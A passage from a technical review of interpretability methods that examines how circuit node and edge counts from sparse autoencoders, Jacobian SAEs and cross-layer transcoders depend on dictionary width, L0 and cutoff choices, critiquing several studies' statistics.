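Z_i and Z_j hold the activations in the earlier and later layers, and each nonzero entry of A is an edge. The penalty λ pushes weak entries to zero. Another regression of the same kind predicts the answer to the task from the last layer's features, and the features with large coefficients become the circuit's starting nodes.

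Yin and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features in each of its 12 layers. They used 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers has about 1.07 billion entries. Doubling the dictionary width would quadruple the number of entries, even if L0 stayed constant. Attribution patching, by contrast, scores only the features that change between prompts.

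In the regression that predicts grammaticality, 82.2% of the coefficients were below 0.01 in absolute value and 86% were below 0.41, which leaves about 5,800 features above the lower cutoff and 4,600 above the higher one. The five largest coefficients were between 10 and 13. Yin and colleagues see this as evidence that only a small subset of features matters, but thousands remain even above the higher cutoff, and a large coefficient contributes little overall if its feature is rarely active.

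The penalty also affects the count far more than the accuracy. Yin and colleagues chose a setting that gave a test accuracy of 72.8%, and the absolute values of its coefficients summed to 9,258. A penalty five times as strong reduced this sum to 1,899 and the accuracy to 72.5%. When the sum was only 0.5, the features had almost no influence, but accuracy was still 69.1%. Thousands of features therefore improved accuracy by less than four percentage points, so these results are weak evidence of how many features the task needs.

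The regression also predicts the linguists' labels rather than GPT-2's own output, so a feature can help predict the label without affecting what the model does. Yin and colleagues found such correlations between layers too, for example between a feature for hunger and thirst and one for words ending in "-self", probably because the example sentences often combine the two. Calling a feature a node in one of these circuits therefore means that it is a useful predictor, which is a weaker claim than saying it has an indirect effect on the model's output.

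The circuits that Yin and colleagues published do not give an edge count for the whole model. They are trees that start from a few final-layer features and go back through earlier layers, and the researchers chose the features for ease of interpretation, with no fixed cutoff. On 16 small artificial models whose true circuits are known, CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.9 out of 3.3 edges per model and added 0.4 false ones. A gradient-based method that also uses integrated gradients missed about 1.7. These error rates suggest that edge counts from either method could be well below the true number, though they may not carry over to SAE features because the test circuits connect whole attention and MLP components.

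### What the counts can show about width

Gemma's agreement circuit has five times as many nodes as Pythia's, although its SAEs are half as wide. This doesn't show that narrower dictionaries give larger circuits, because any of three other differences could outweigh the effect of width. Gemma has more than four times as many layers, more than four times as many active features per token, and SAEs with a different activation function.

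Which model has the larger circuit also varies across tasks. Marks and colleagues built circuits for a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies, to find and remove features related to gender. Pythia's circuit was larger, with 67 features to Gemma's 46. Yin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the same models and reported 49 selected features for Pythia and 65 for Gemma. CircuitLasso selected 41 for Pythia and 55 for Gemma. The dictionaries had the same widths throughout, so the differences must come from choices such as thresholds and which features people judged relevant.

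Li and Subramani varied SAE width while holding the model and tasks fixed. They expected wider SAEs to split features and so make circuits less consistent across examples. They repeated their analysis of addition, the colour questions and indirect objects with SAEs of about 65,000 features per layer, four times the original width. The task circuit covered the same share of each example's circuit as before on the colour questions and indirect objects, and a slightly smaller share on addition.

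This is some evidence against heavy splitting among the shared features. If one of them had split into several features that were each important in fewer than half of the examples, they would all have dropped out of the task circuit and coverage would have fallen. The test is weakest for indirect objects, where the shared features seem to encode a template that every example contains. A template feature could split by topic or genre without affecting these prompts. The features that select the name are more likely to split, but most of them were already outside the task circuit at the original width.

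Coverage is also a ratio, so it can stay constant while the number of nodes changes. If the wider SAEs doubled both the per-example circuits and the features they share, coverage would be the same but the task circuit would have twice as many nodes. Such doubling is less likely if L0 stayed near 100, because L0 limits the number of candidate features at each token. But the method counts a feature once even if it is active at several tokens. If a wider dictionary uses a different feature at each of those tokens, the count for the whole prompt rises even though L0 does not.

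## Features that matter to the output: a sweep over seven widths

Counting features at several dictionary widths can show whether a wider dictionary gives a task more nodes, which coverage ratios can't show. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Layers* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) and its companion paper, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, kept the model, layer and text fixed while the SAE grew 64-fold, and counted the features with a sizeable effect on the output at each width.

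### The count at layer 12

Sarkar and Deka studied Gemma 2 2B using SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues, which take the residual stream after layer 12 as input and have between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features. They ran 200 prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection, and used attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect on the output at the last token. They set a cutoff on this effect so that the top 2% of features in the narrowest SAE passed, or 328 features, and applied the same absolute cutoff to the wider SAEs. Because their choice of cutoff fixed the starting count at 328, only the changes from that count are findings.

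In the main series, Sarkar and Deka picked SAEs with about the same L0 at every width.

| SAE width | Features above the cutoff | Change from previous width |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | |
| 32,768 | 240 | −27% |
| 65,536 | 171 | −29% |
| 131,072 | 532 | +211% |
| 262,144 | 488 | −8% |
| 524,288 | 763 | +56% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | +87% |

From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the count grew 4.35 times. The number of features that fired on the prompts grew 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566. If each count follows a power of the width, its exponent is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of 64:

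$$\alpha_{fire} = \frac{\ln 15.6}{\ln 64} \approx 0.66, \qquad \alpha_{effect} = \frac{\ln 4.35}{\ln 64} \approx 0.35 .$$

Doubling the width would then add about 58% to the features that fire and 28% to the features above the cutoff. No single doubling in the table gives an increase close to 28%, so the second exponent describes the overall change from the smallest width to the largest better than it describes the individual doublings.

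The first exponent is probably too low, because the sample of text is small. At the narrowest width, 97.5% of the features fired, so more text could hardly have raised the count, but at the widest only 24% fired. The 200 prompts contain at most about 100,000 tokens, and with an L0 near 100, the average feature of the widest SAE fires about once in 10,000 tokens. Many of the rarer features would therefore not have fired in this sample. More text would add features mainly at the larger widths, which would raise the exponent.

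The number of features that fire can also grow slowly when there is more data per feature. *ELROND* (2026) reports a sweep on an image-generating diffusion model, with exactly 32 features active on each input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 features, the number that fired at least once rose from 1,497 to 9,228, an exponent of about 0.52. The 50,000 inputs gave even the widest dictionary an average of 24 activations per feature, so a shortage of data explains the slow growth less well there. However, all the inputs concerned a single concept, and a narrow topic probably needs fewer features than general text.

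### Matched and drifting L0

Sarkar and Deka also ran the sweep without matching L0, on the "canonical" SAEs that a widely used software library uses by default. They reported counts of 328, 407, 731, 4,516, 13,960 and 28,801. The last count is 88 times the first, so the number of features above the cutoff grew faster than the dictionary. It is also 20 times the highest count in the matched series.

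This contrast is the study's most useful result for comparing widths. Someone who downloaded the default SAE at each width would conclude that the number of important features grows faster than the dictionary, while someone who matched L0, using the same model, layer, text and cutoff, would conclude that it grows roughly as the cube root of dictionary width. A change in a circuit's node count between two widths therefore means little unless we know the L0 of both dictionaries, and even then it would be better to have results at several L0 values for each width.

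Sarkar and Deka attribute this to more features firing per token in the wider canonical SAEs, which gives more features a chance to pass the cutoff and also raises their individual scores. Another of their experiments shows that having more features fire can increase the number that pass. When they replaced the encoder of the narrowest SAE with a random one, 16,367 of its 16,384 features fired and 3,040 passed the cutoff, about nine times as many as with the original encoder.

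However, the canonical SAEs do not seem to differ enough in L0 for that to be the full explanation. The model card of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* defines them as the SAEs with an average L0 closest to 100. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists an L0 of 82 for a layer-12 SAE with 16,384 features and 107 for the SAE with a million features. L0 therefore rises by 30%, while the count rises 88-fold. Either the scores are extremely sensitive to L0, or something else also differs between the two series.

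The unmatched series has only six values for seven widths, and it is unclear which width is missing. Sarkar and Deka describe a dip at 65,536 features, but the printed values rise at every step. The series is good evidence that the choice of SAE can change the count by a large factor, but it doesn't reliably show how fast the count grows at any particular L0.

A matched series may also hold the wide SAEs below their best L0, but the evidence is mixed. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, trained SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and chose L0 targets in a separate pilot. For BatchTopK SAEs, they chose 400 at 16,384 features and 800 at 524,288. For Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, the targets did not rise over that range.

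### The dip at 65,536 features

In the matched series, the count falls by almost half over the first two doublings, then triples to 532 at 131,072 features. Sarkar and Deka attribute the low point to feature splitting, which can leave all of a feature's children below a fixed cutoff. Splitting could explain the fall but does not by itself explain the jump, because it should continue at the larger width and keep pushing the count down. New features with large effects would have to appear suddenly at that width.

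Imperfect L0 matching is another possible explanation. Google released layer-12 SAEs with 262,144 features at L0 values of 11, 21, 36, 67, 121 and 243. Each value is about 1.7 to 2 times the one before, so the closest available SAE can miss a target by up to about 40%. Sarkar and Deka write in their discussion of the unmatched series that the canonical SAE with 65,536 features has a systematically higher L0, but Neuronpedia lists its L0 as 72, below the narrowest SAE's 82.

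The dip could also be an accident of the particular SAEs, because the series has only one per width. The error bars come from resampling features within each SAE, so they don't include how much the count would vary between training runs. That variation could be large, because *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Training several SAEs per width could show whether the difference between 171 and 328 is real or just noise.

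### Does the count level off?

Sarkar and Deka argue that the count approaches a ceiling set by the model. Their candidate is a property of the Jacobian, the matrix J of derivatives of the model's output with respect to the activations at the layer. Averaging JᵀJ over inputs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ measure how strongly the output responds to different directions. With pᵢ as each eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is

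$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If the output responded equally to 100 directions and to no others, κ would be 100. It can never exceed the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which is 2,304 for this model. Sarkar and Deka call κ the layer's causal dimensionality and estimate it by fitting

$$N(m) = \hat\kappa\,\big(1-e^{-m/881{,}000}\big)$$

to the counts, where m is the SAE's width. The fit puts the ceiling at about 1,990, or 86% of 2,304. By this estimate the widest SAE has reached around 70% of it, and reaching 95% would take about 2.6 million features.

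The fit leaves out the first three of the seven widths, so it estimates two free parameters from four points. A standard 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0 to 4,225, and one from resampling runs from 545 to 5,130. The ratio of the ceiling to 2,304 is just as uncertain, because dividing by a constant leaves the relative uncertainty unchanged. The resampling interval corresponds to ratios from 0.24 to 2.2. Sarkar and Deka accept that the absolute number is uncertain but call the ratio robust because different fits put it between 0.77 and 0.86. Those fits agree because they use much the same data.

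The counts also show little sign of levelling off. The last doubling of width raised the count by 87%, whereas the fitted curve predicts 55%. At 131,072 features, the curve gives 275 and the actual count is 532. A straight line, which has no ceiling, also has two parameters and fits the same four points with less than a third of the squared error. Four points are too few to establish either shape, but they give no reason to prefer a curve that flattens.

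The widest SAE has a large influence on these results. Without it, the number of features that matter to the output grows by a factor of 2.3 over a 32-fold range of widths, and the exponent falls from 0.35 to 0.24. Lieberum and colleagues trained the million-feature SAEs on 16 billion tokens, twice as many as they used for the SAEs with 32,768 to 524,288 features, and with a different range of sparsity penalties. They left the million-feature SAEs out of the series they built for studying width.

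Even if the number of features had a real ceiling, that ceiling would not have to equal a rank, because several features can write along nearly the same direction and each counts separately. Sarkar and Deka use this argument to explain how the unmatched count could reach 28,801 when the rank cannot exceed 2,304. But the same argument undermines their estimate of 1,990 for κ, which treats the ceiling of a feature count as if it were the rank. Their more direct measure, the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is about 280. This is only a lower bound on κ, so it is consistent with 1,990 but also with a value several times smaller.

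Results from Vafaii and colleagues suggest that a plateau in the number of useful features, if someone found one, could come from the training method rather than the layer. They compared standard SAEs, such as BatchTopK, with BeFOND, a dictionary that has no encoder and finds the active features for each input by repeated adjustment. One test measured how accurately a single feature detects a concept, averaged over 113 tasks. As width increased from 16,384 to 524,288 features, BatchTopK's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.3% and BeFOND's from 77.1% to 78.9%. On a test of whether features can change one fact about an entity without disturbing others, BatchTopK's score rose from 0.729 to 0.748 and BeFOND's from 0.786 to 0.827. Both tests measure the quality of features rather than their number, and the differences in concept detection are small.

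### Looser and stricter cutoffs

Sarkar and Deka decided before running the robustness test that it would pass if the count grew less than tenfold across the full range of widths for at least four of five cutoffs. Only three cutoffs met this criterion, and Sarkar and Deka report the test as a failure.

| Cutoff, relative to the original | Growth from narrowest to widest SAE |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 times |
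| 0.3 | 12.3 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 4.4 times |

Sarkar and Deka argue that signal can't be separated from noise at the two looser cutoffs. They may be right, since gradient estimates of tiny effects are unreliable. But then the exponent depends on where one assumes the noise begins. At a tenth of the original cutoff, the exponent is 0.74, higher than the 0.66 for features that fire. The central claim, that the number of features with an effect grows more slowly than the number that fire, is therefore true only above a certain effect size.

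Many small effects can add up, so a circuit that keeps only strong features might grow slowly with dictionary width while the number of features needed to reproduce most of the model's behaviour grows much faster.

A second sweep, in an appendix, gives a more favourable result: growth stays between 4.0 and 4.7 times for cutoffs from a quarter of the original to four times the original. Sarkar and Deka call this a 64-fold range, but it is 16-fold. The result conflicts with the main sweep, where growth was 12.3 times at 0.3 of the original cutoff and 21.4 times at 0.1, so growth at a quarter should fall between those figures. A caption instead gives the range as the original cutoff to one 64 times stricter. That would remove the conflict over loose cutoffs, but the range would then include a cutoff three times the original, where the main sweep gave 3.1, also outside the 4.0 to 4.7 range. Until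 someone reconciles the two sweeps, the main sweep is the safer guide, even though it failed its own criterion.

### What it means to pass the cutoff

According to the project's data page, 97.9% of the features that fire have no measurable causal effect. This figure follows almost directly from the choice of cutoff. If the cutoff is set so that 2% of all features pass, and nearly all features fire, about 98% of those that fire must fall below it. Their estimated effects are smaller than those of the rest, but not necessarily zero.

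Whether a feature passes also depends less on its learned direction than the label suggests. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the SAE's decoder with random directions, 225 features still passed, compared with 328 in the original. When they kept the decoder's vectors but shuffled them among the features, 170 passed, more than half the original count, even though every feature had lost the direction it had learned. How often and how strongly features fire seems to account for much of the count.

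To check the method against known answers, Sarkar and Deka built an artificial dataset with 500 features in 64 dimensions, of which 50 affected the output. They trained SAEs at eight widths, three times each, and looked for the 50 directions among the high-scoring features. They found none in any of the 24 runs, even when they counted a cosine similarity of 0.3 as a match. This is surprising because roughly one pair of random directions in 130 is at least that similar in 64 dimensions, so a few dozen random features should match several of the 50. Either very few features scored high enough to be checked or the test has a fault. Sarkar and Deka conclude that attribution patching measures activation patterns and does not recover causal directions, but a test that does worse than chance is weak evidence for any conclusion.

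The estimates look reasonable for large effects. On 1,000 random features of the narrowest SAE, the rankings from attribution patching and from actual interventions had a correlation of 0.84, and above 0.95 among the top 5%. The two methods also agreed 98% of the time on which features pass, but a method that rejected every feature would agree with the interventions about as often.

### Other SAEs and other models

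On Gemma 2 2B, Sarkar and Deka repeated the count with TopK SAEs and plain ReLU SAEs over a 16-fold range of widths. The count grew by a factor of 1.32 with TopK and 1.56 with ReLU, similar to the factor of 1.49 in the matched series over its first 16-fold increase in width. The count therefore grows slowly with all three types of SAE at moderate widths. Most of the 4.35-fold rise comes from the last two doublings, which have not been replicated.

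The type of SAE affects the count more than width does. On Pythia-70M, four types of equal width gave counts with a standard deviation of 44.5% of their mean, above the 20% limit set in advance. In three of the four types, features that fire rarely were more likely to pass, with correlations from −0.10 to −0.70. In TopK SAEs, frequent features were more likely to pass, with a correlation of 0.74. Widening a dictionary makes the average feature rarer, so the same increase in width could affect the count differently in different types.

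The replication on Llama-3.1-8B uses a TopK SAE with 131,072 features on the MLP output of layer 23. In total, 122,559 features fired and 2,622 passed the cutoff, so 97.86% of those that fired fell below it, compared with 97.95% for Gemma. But Sarkar and Deka set a new cutoff for Llama at the top 2%, and 2% of 131,072 is 2,621. The close match therefore mostly confirms that nearly all features fire in both SAEs. A third model, Pythia-410M, gave 95.23% because 58% of its SAE's features never fired. Llama and Pythia were each tested at only one width, so their results can't show how the number of features that pass grows with width.

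The same circularity affects the claim that κ does not change with model size. At a width of 16,384 features, the method picks 2% of the features in each model, so Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B both have 328 above the cutoff. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this but still list the claim among their conclusions. Testing the claim would take a full sweep of widths on the larger model.

A sweep on attention outputs would be a better test of the proposed ceiling. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that attention outputs have a much lower rank than the residual stream or MLP outputs. Activation rank is a different quantity from κ, but if the number of available directions limits the number of important features, their number should flatten at a smaller width for attention outputs.

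### From 200 prompts to one

The counts above pool 200 prompts, while an attribution graph covers only one. With L0 matched, a prompt's raw graph stays about the same size, so the 15.6-fold increase is in the variety of features across prompts. The 1,427 features above the cutoff could mean about seven per prompt with no overlap, or hundreds per prompt with heavy overlap. A single prompt's circuit could therefore grow, shrink or stay the same size while the pooled count rises from 328 to 1,427. The study doesn't count edges because it looks at one layer at a time.

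Pooled counts also miss features that matter for a particular task. Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against 56 features from layer 4 of Pythia-70M in Marks and colleagues' agreement circuit. On agreement sentences, the top 2% of the SAE's features (656) included 43 of the 56, and the top 5% (1,639) included 55. On general text, they recovered only 4% of the 56. Sarkar and Deka nevertheless describe the features that pass on general text as the union of many task circuits, and their number as an upper limit on its size. That number cannot be an upper limit if general text misses almost all of a known circuit.

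Extending the method to a whole circuit would require deciding how to set cutoffs in different layers. Sarkar and Deka report that the score at which the top 2% begins drops 20-fold from layer 1 to layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B. This implies that an absolute cutoff set in an early layer would remove more features in late layers, although they warn that a single absolute cutoff would count too many features there.

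A per-prompt comparison would also need to measure every dictionary at the same token. Researchers often measure a feature at the token where it fires most strongly, and Noël found that this token changes with the dictionary. Among six SAEs that started from the same initial state but differed in one training choice, the token matched between any two for only 13.9% of features. Differences between SAEs in a given feature's effect made up 7.6% of the variance when each SAE was measured at its own tokens, and practically none when all six were measured at the same ones. Sarkar and Deka avoid this problem by always reading the output at the last token, although that gives them only 200 places where a feature's effect can appear.

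## Edges between features: what Jacobian sparsity measures

Counting edges requires dictionaries at two places in the model, one for each end of an edge. Separately trained SAEs at neighbouring layers can supply both, but the count is unreliable. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely SAE features interact in small language models, notes that a feature found at one layer may be missing from the next layer's SAE, split into several features there, or absorbed into a correlated one. These mismatches create edges that come from how the SAEs were trained, not from the model. One remedy is to train the two dictionaries together and penalise the connections between them.

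### Two SAEs around one MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for a single MLP. They train one TopK SAE on the MLP's input x and another on its output y. The function that takes input features to output features is

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k .$$

From right to left, τ_k keeps the k largest input features, the decoder d_x turns them into an MLP input, f is the MLP, and the encoder e_y turns the result into output features. The Jacobian J of this function holds one slope for every pair of features. The entry J_ij is the rate at which output feature i changes when input feature j changes. The training loss adds up the sizes of these slopes:

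$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

With λ = 0, this trains two ordinary SAEs. A positive λ favours pairs of dictionaries in which each output feature depends strongly on only a few input features.

With about 32,000 features in each SAE, J has about a billion entries per token. Nearly all of them are zero. An input feature outside the top k has no effect because τ_k removes it, and an output feature outside the top k stays at zero when an input changes slightly. Only pairs with both features active can have a nonzero entry, and there are k² of them. For GPT-2-style MLPs, Farnik and colleagues derive this small block directly:

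$$J^{active} = \big(W_y^{enc}W_2\big)\;\phi'(z)\;\big(W_1 W_x^{dec}\big).$$

W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weight matrices, φ′(z) holds the slopes of its neurons on the current token, and the SAE matrices contain only the rows and columns of active features. With this shortcut, the penalty adds about 9% to the time it takes to train two SAEs on Pythia-70M. A pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes and a single ordinary SAE took 33.

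At k = 32, the Jacobian for a token has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 nonzero entries, whether each SAE has 32,000 features or 32 million. Doubling k raises this limit to 4,096.

### What the penalty changes

The L1 penalty does not produce exact zeros among pairs of active features. On a given token, an ordinary pair of SAEs and a Jacobian pair can both have close to 1,024 nonzero edges, but they differ in the size of those edges. Farnik and colleagues therefore count the edges above a small cutoff, usually 0.01, and average the count over 10 million tokens. On all three Pythia models they tested, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer edges above the cutoff than ordinary SAEs with the same k.

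One of the strongest edges found, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, joins two features that are both active on the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" before "'t". On one example, the slope was 0.40, the input feature's activation was 19.4 and the output feature's was 6.2. The slope times the input activation is about 7.8, so this edge alone is large enough to account for the whole output activation.

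The choice of λ strongly affects the number of edges. On Pythia-410M, a λ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser, while the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well. On Pythia-70M, the best value was about 1. Above 1, every measure of quality got worse, and almost all the damage was in the output SAE. Jacobian and ordinary SAEs had about the same automated scores for how well short descriptions predict a feature's activity.

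Farnik and colleagues also varied width and k on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. At k = 32, adding features improved reconstruction but also increased the number of dead features, which rose faster in the output SAE than in the input SAE. Raising k improved reconstruction and reduced the number of dead features, but it also raised the k² limit on edges. Their stated conclusions from the width sweep are about quality and dead features, so the sweep does not show whether the number of entries above 0.01 rises or falls as the dictionary widens, and the k² limit allows either.

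A sparse Jacobian matters only if it reflects something the model learned. Farnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary SAEs scored about as well for interpretability on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one, so they also compared Jacobians on random and trained transformers. Jacobians were much sparser on the trained model. The sparsity penalty also produced a larger relative improvement there, which suggests that the penalty relies on learned structure.

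The control can mistake smaller slopes for sparser connections. If training only halved an MLP's output, every slope would halve and more of them would fall below 0.01, so the Jacobian would appear sparser even though the pattern of connections had not changed. Farnik and colleagues checked for this problem when comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones. They compared norms that respond to the many small entries with norms that respond mainly to the few largest. If the penalty only shrank the Jacobian, all the norms would fall by about the same proportion. The first kind fell while the second stayed roughly level, so most of the effect is real sparsity. The comparison between trained and random models needs the same check.

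### From slopes to actual effects

A slope describes the effect of a very small change, but a feature with a slope near zero could still have a large effect when switched off. Farnik and colleagues tested a larger change by subtracting 1 from an input feature's activation, whose median value was 2.5. Over 10 million pairs on Pythia-410M, the slope matched the size of the actual change 97.7% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% of the functions from one input feature to one output feature were straight lines. Another 10% were flat at zero up to a threshold and straight beyond it, and 2% had some other shape. Straight lines were more common in Jacobian SAEs than in ordinary SAEs, so the penalty makes the relationship more linear.

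Most of the exceptions have a slope near zero and a large actual change. They occur when the output feature is barely active, so a small push drops it out of the top k and its activation falls to zero. Each token has up to 1,024 pairs, so an exception rate of 2.3% means up to about 24 exceptions per token. If only a few dozen or a few hundred entries exceed 0.01, counting them misses a noticeable share of the large effects.

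### Whether 0.01 means the same at every width

A fixed cutoff means the same thing for two dictionaries only if their slopes are on the same scale. Farnik and colleagues give statistics for three Jacobian SAE pairs, all with k = 32 and 64 times as many features as the model has dimensions. The typical slope differs widely across the three pairs.

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-160M, layer 7 | Pythia-410M, layer 15 |
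|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 32,768 | 49,152 | 65,536 |
| Median size of an entry | 0.0087 | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |
| Mean size of an entry | 0.0133 | 0.0072 | 0.0019 |
| Times a pair was active together, median | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Times a pair was active together, mean | 179 | 63 | 119 |

Each size is a pair's average over the tokens on which both features were active. On Pythia-70M, the cutoff of 0.01 is close to the median, so about half the pairs exceed it. On Pythia-410M, it is about 15 times the median, so only the largest values exceed it. The penalty is unlikely to explain this difference, because Farnik and colleagues generally used a weaker one on the larger model. The widest SAEs in the table have the smallest slopes, but the models and layers also differ, so this isn't evidence that width affects the slopes.

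The scale is better controlled within one layer of one model, because Farnik and colleagues keep every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise, halving a feature's decoder vector and doubling its activations would halve all its slopes without changing the reconstruction.

Fixed lengths do not entirely solve the problem, because wider dictionaries can combine features. Suppose a narrow dictionary has separate input features for red and for triangles, which are equally active and have perpendicular decoder vectors. Each has a slope of 0.008 to some output feature, which is too small to count as an edge. A wider dictionary replaces them with one feature for red triangles, whose decoder vector has length 1 and points halfway between the two. Its slope is (0.008 + 0.008)/√2, or about 0.0113, so the edge count rises from zero to one even though the MLP receives the same input and does the same thing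 with it.

Multiplying each slope by the input feature's activation helps, because it gives the edge's contribution on that token. In the example, the two old contributions add up exactly to the new one. Attribution graphs also define an edge as this product. A cutoff on contributions still depends on the output feature's scale, so a comparison across widths should express each edge as a share of everything that feeds into that feature.

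Another option, which needs no cutoff, is to compute an effective number of entries, (L₁/L₂)², where L₁ is the sum of the absolute values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. If n entries are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, the result is n. Multiplying every entry by the same nonzero constant doesn't change the result. Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) had already used this measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* for the effects of features on the model's output. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, set one feature at a time to zero, and recorded the change in every logit over 16 tokens, starting with the token where they made the change. They then divided the effective number of changed logits by the total number of logits.

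SAE features each noticeably moved 10 to 14% of the logits, compared with 60% for single dimensions of the residual stream and about 64% in theory for random vectors. The SAE features' effects are sparse relative to these baselines, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even at 10% one feature noticeably moves around 5,000 logits at each position.

Wider dictionaries generally had sparser effects. Raising k also made each feature's effects sparser, but the trend reversed at k = 512, where the number of active features approaches the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Doubling k would still increase the total number of effects on the output, because the share of the output that each feature affected varied only between 10 and 14%. Edges per feature and edges per token can therefore move in opposite directions, and the same could happen with width if L0 also changes.

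### Edges across the whole dictionary

The k² limit applies to a single token. Over a large body of text, the number of distinct edges keeps growing because different features are active on different tokens. The last two rows of the table show that, across 10,000 web pages on Pythia-70M, pairs that were active together at least once were active together 179 times on average, but half of them no more than three times. If the pages averaged 500 tokens, there were roughly 29 million such pairs, which is about 28,000 times the limit for a single token but less than 3% of the 1.07 billion possible pairs.

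For a CLT, the fixed connection that the weights create between two features is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec}^{s\to\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle ,$$

where the sum runs over the layers between the source s and the target t. Almost every V_st is nonzero, and the researchers who trained the CLTs for 18L and Haiku call the useless part of these connections interference. They examined a feature that makes 18L name a game, and many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games.

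To find out how common this is, they sampled 1,000 features that appear in graphs of addition prompts and looked at all their connections over about 150 million tokens. Many of the connections joined features that were never active together, including a significant share of those with the largest positive weights (above the 99.9999th percentile).

Most pairs of features in a large dictionary could not have been active together in a sample of this size. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features and an L0 of 88, so each token has about 3,600 active pairs that span two layers. A sample of 150 million tokens gives at most 550 billion observations of such pairs, but the dictionary contains about 47 trillion of them. At least 98.8% would never be active together in the sample, whatever their weights.

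The finding about large positive weights is still informative. An average feature in this CLT fires about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens, and if it strongly excited another feature, the two should be active together on some of those tokens. Rare features and inputs that cancel the excitation could explain some of the cases where this doesn't happen. Strong negative weights have to be interpreted differently because a feature that suppresses another prevents the two from being active together.

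As width grows, interference increases the edge count of the whole dictionary for reasons that have little to do with the model. If the distribution of weights stays the same, doubling the width quadruples the number of connections above any fixed weight. But if L0 is also constant, the number of pairs of features that can be active together in a given amount of text does not rise, so a growing fraction of the large weights would be interference.

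One correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V^{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij},$$

where i is the source and j is the target. Pairs that are never active together get a score of zero. For the game feature, the strongest connections became much easier to interpret. But some very small weights rose to the top because their features often occur together, so the ranking depends heavily on these statistics, and the correction handles suppression poorly. The other approach is to restrict the dictionary to a narrow subject. Among the 2,931 features of 18L that are prominent in two-digit addition, most connections made sense.

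### Dictionaries with a limited number of connections

Sparsely connected CLTs deal with interference during training. Each feature may receive input only from a fixed set of earlier features, which the training selects. A mask M of zeros and ones multiplies the connection weights,

$$\tilde{V} = M \odot V ,$$

and a penalty pushes the entries of M to zero. Two features are either connected on every input or on none, so an edge needs no cutoff. This is stricter than a Jacobian penalty, which allows an output feature to depend on a different handful of input features on each token.

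The method's developer tested it on the six layers of Pythia-70M, using a CLT and an attention SAE at each layer. The dictionaries were small, with 4,096 features each, or eight times the width of the residual stream. Stronger penalties on the mask gave fewer connections and worse reconstruction. The developer inspected features from a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature. One of them, which responds to capitalised words after "of", had 169 connections. Many features and connections in that run were interpretable, but the developer expects a clear gain over ordinary dictionaries only below about 20 connections per feature.

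Two problems make the experiment's counts hard to interpret. Many features died in training, about as many as in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way. Reconstruction was also poor even with every connection allowed, because each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. In addition, the masks don't cover everything, since every feature also takes input directly from the model's initial residual stream, and the attention patterns come from the original model.

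If the number of connections per feature stayed constant as dictionaries widened, the total number of edges would grow in proportion to width rather than its square. However, feature splitting tends to increase the number of connections per feature. A feature that depends on whether the text is about an animal could take input from one "animal" feature in a narrow dictionary, but might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" in a wider one. The developer saw cases of this kind, but nobody has yet measured the number of connections across a series of widths.

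Such a series would take a lot of memory, because the mask has an entry for every possible connection between every two dictionaries. Twelve dictionaries of 4,096 features form 66 pairs and need about 1.1 billion entries. At 32,768 features, they would need about 71 billion. The developer proposes to begin training without a mask, use how often features occur together to find perhaps 1,000 likely inputs for each feature, and train a mask for only those inputs. Memory for the mask would then grow in proportion to width.

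### Features just below the top k

The Jacobian gives a slope of zero to every output feature outside the top k. That is correct for very small changes, but a larger change can bring new features into the top k. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Each SAE has 32,768 features and k = 16 or 32.

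Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When the set changed, features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Their share is this large because, under TopK, a feature that just makes it into the top k jumps from zero to about the lowest active value. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where activations rise smoothly from zero, the features that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

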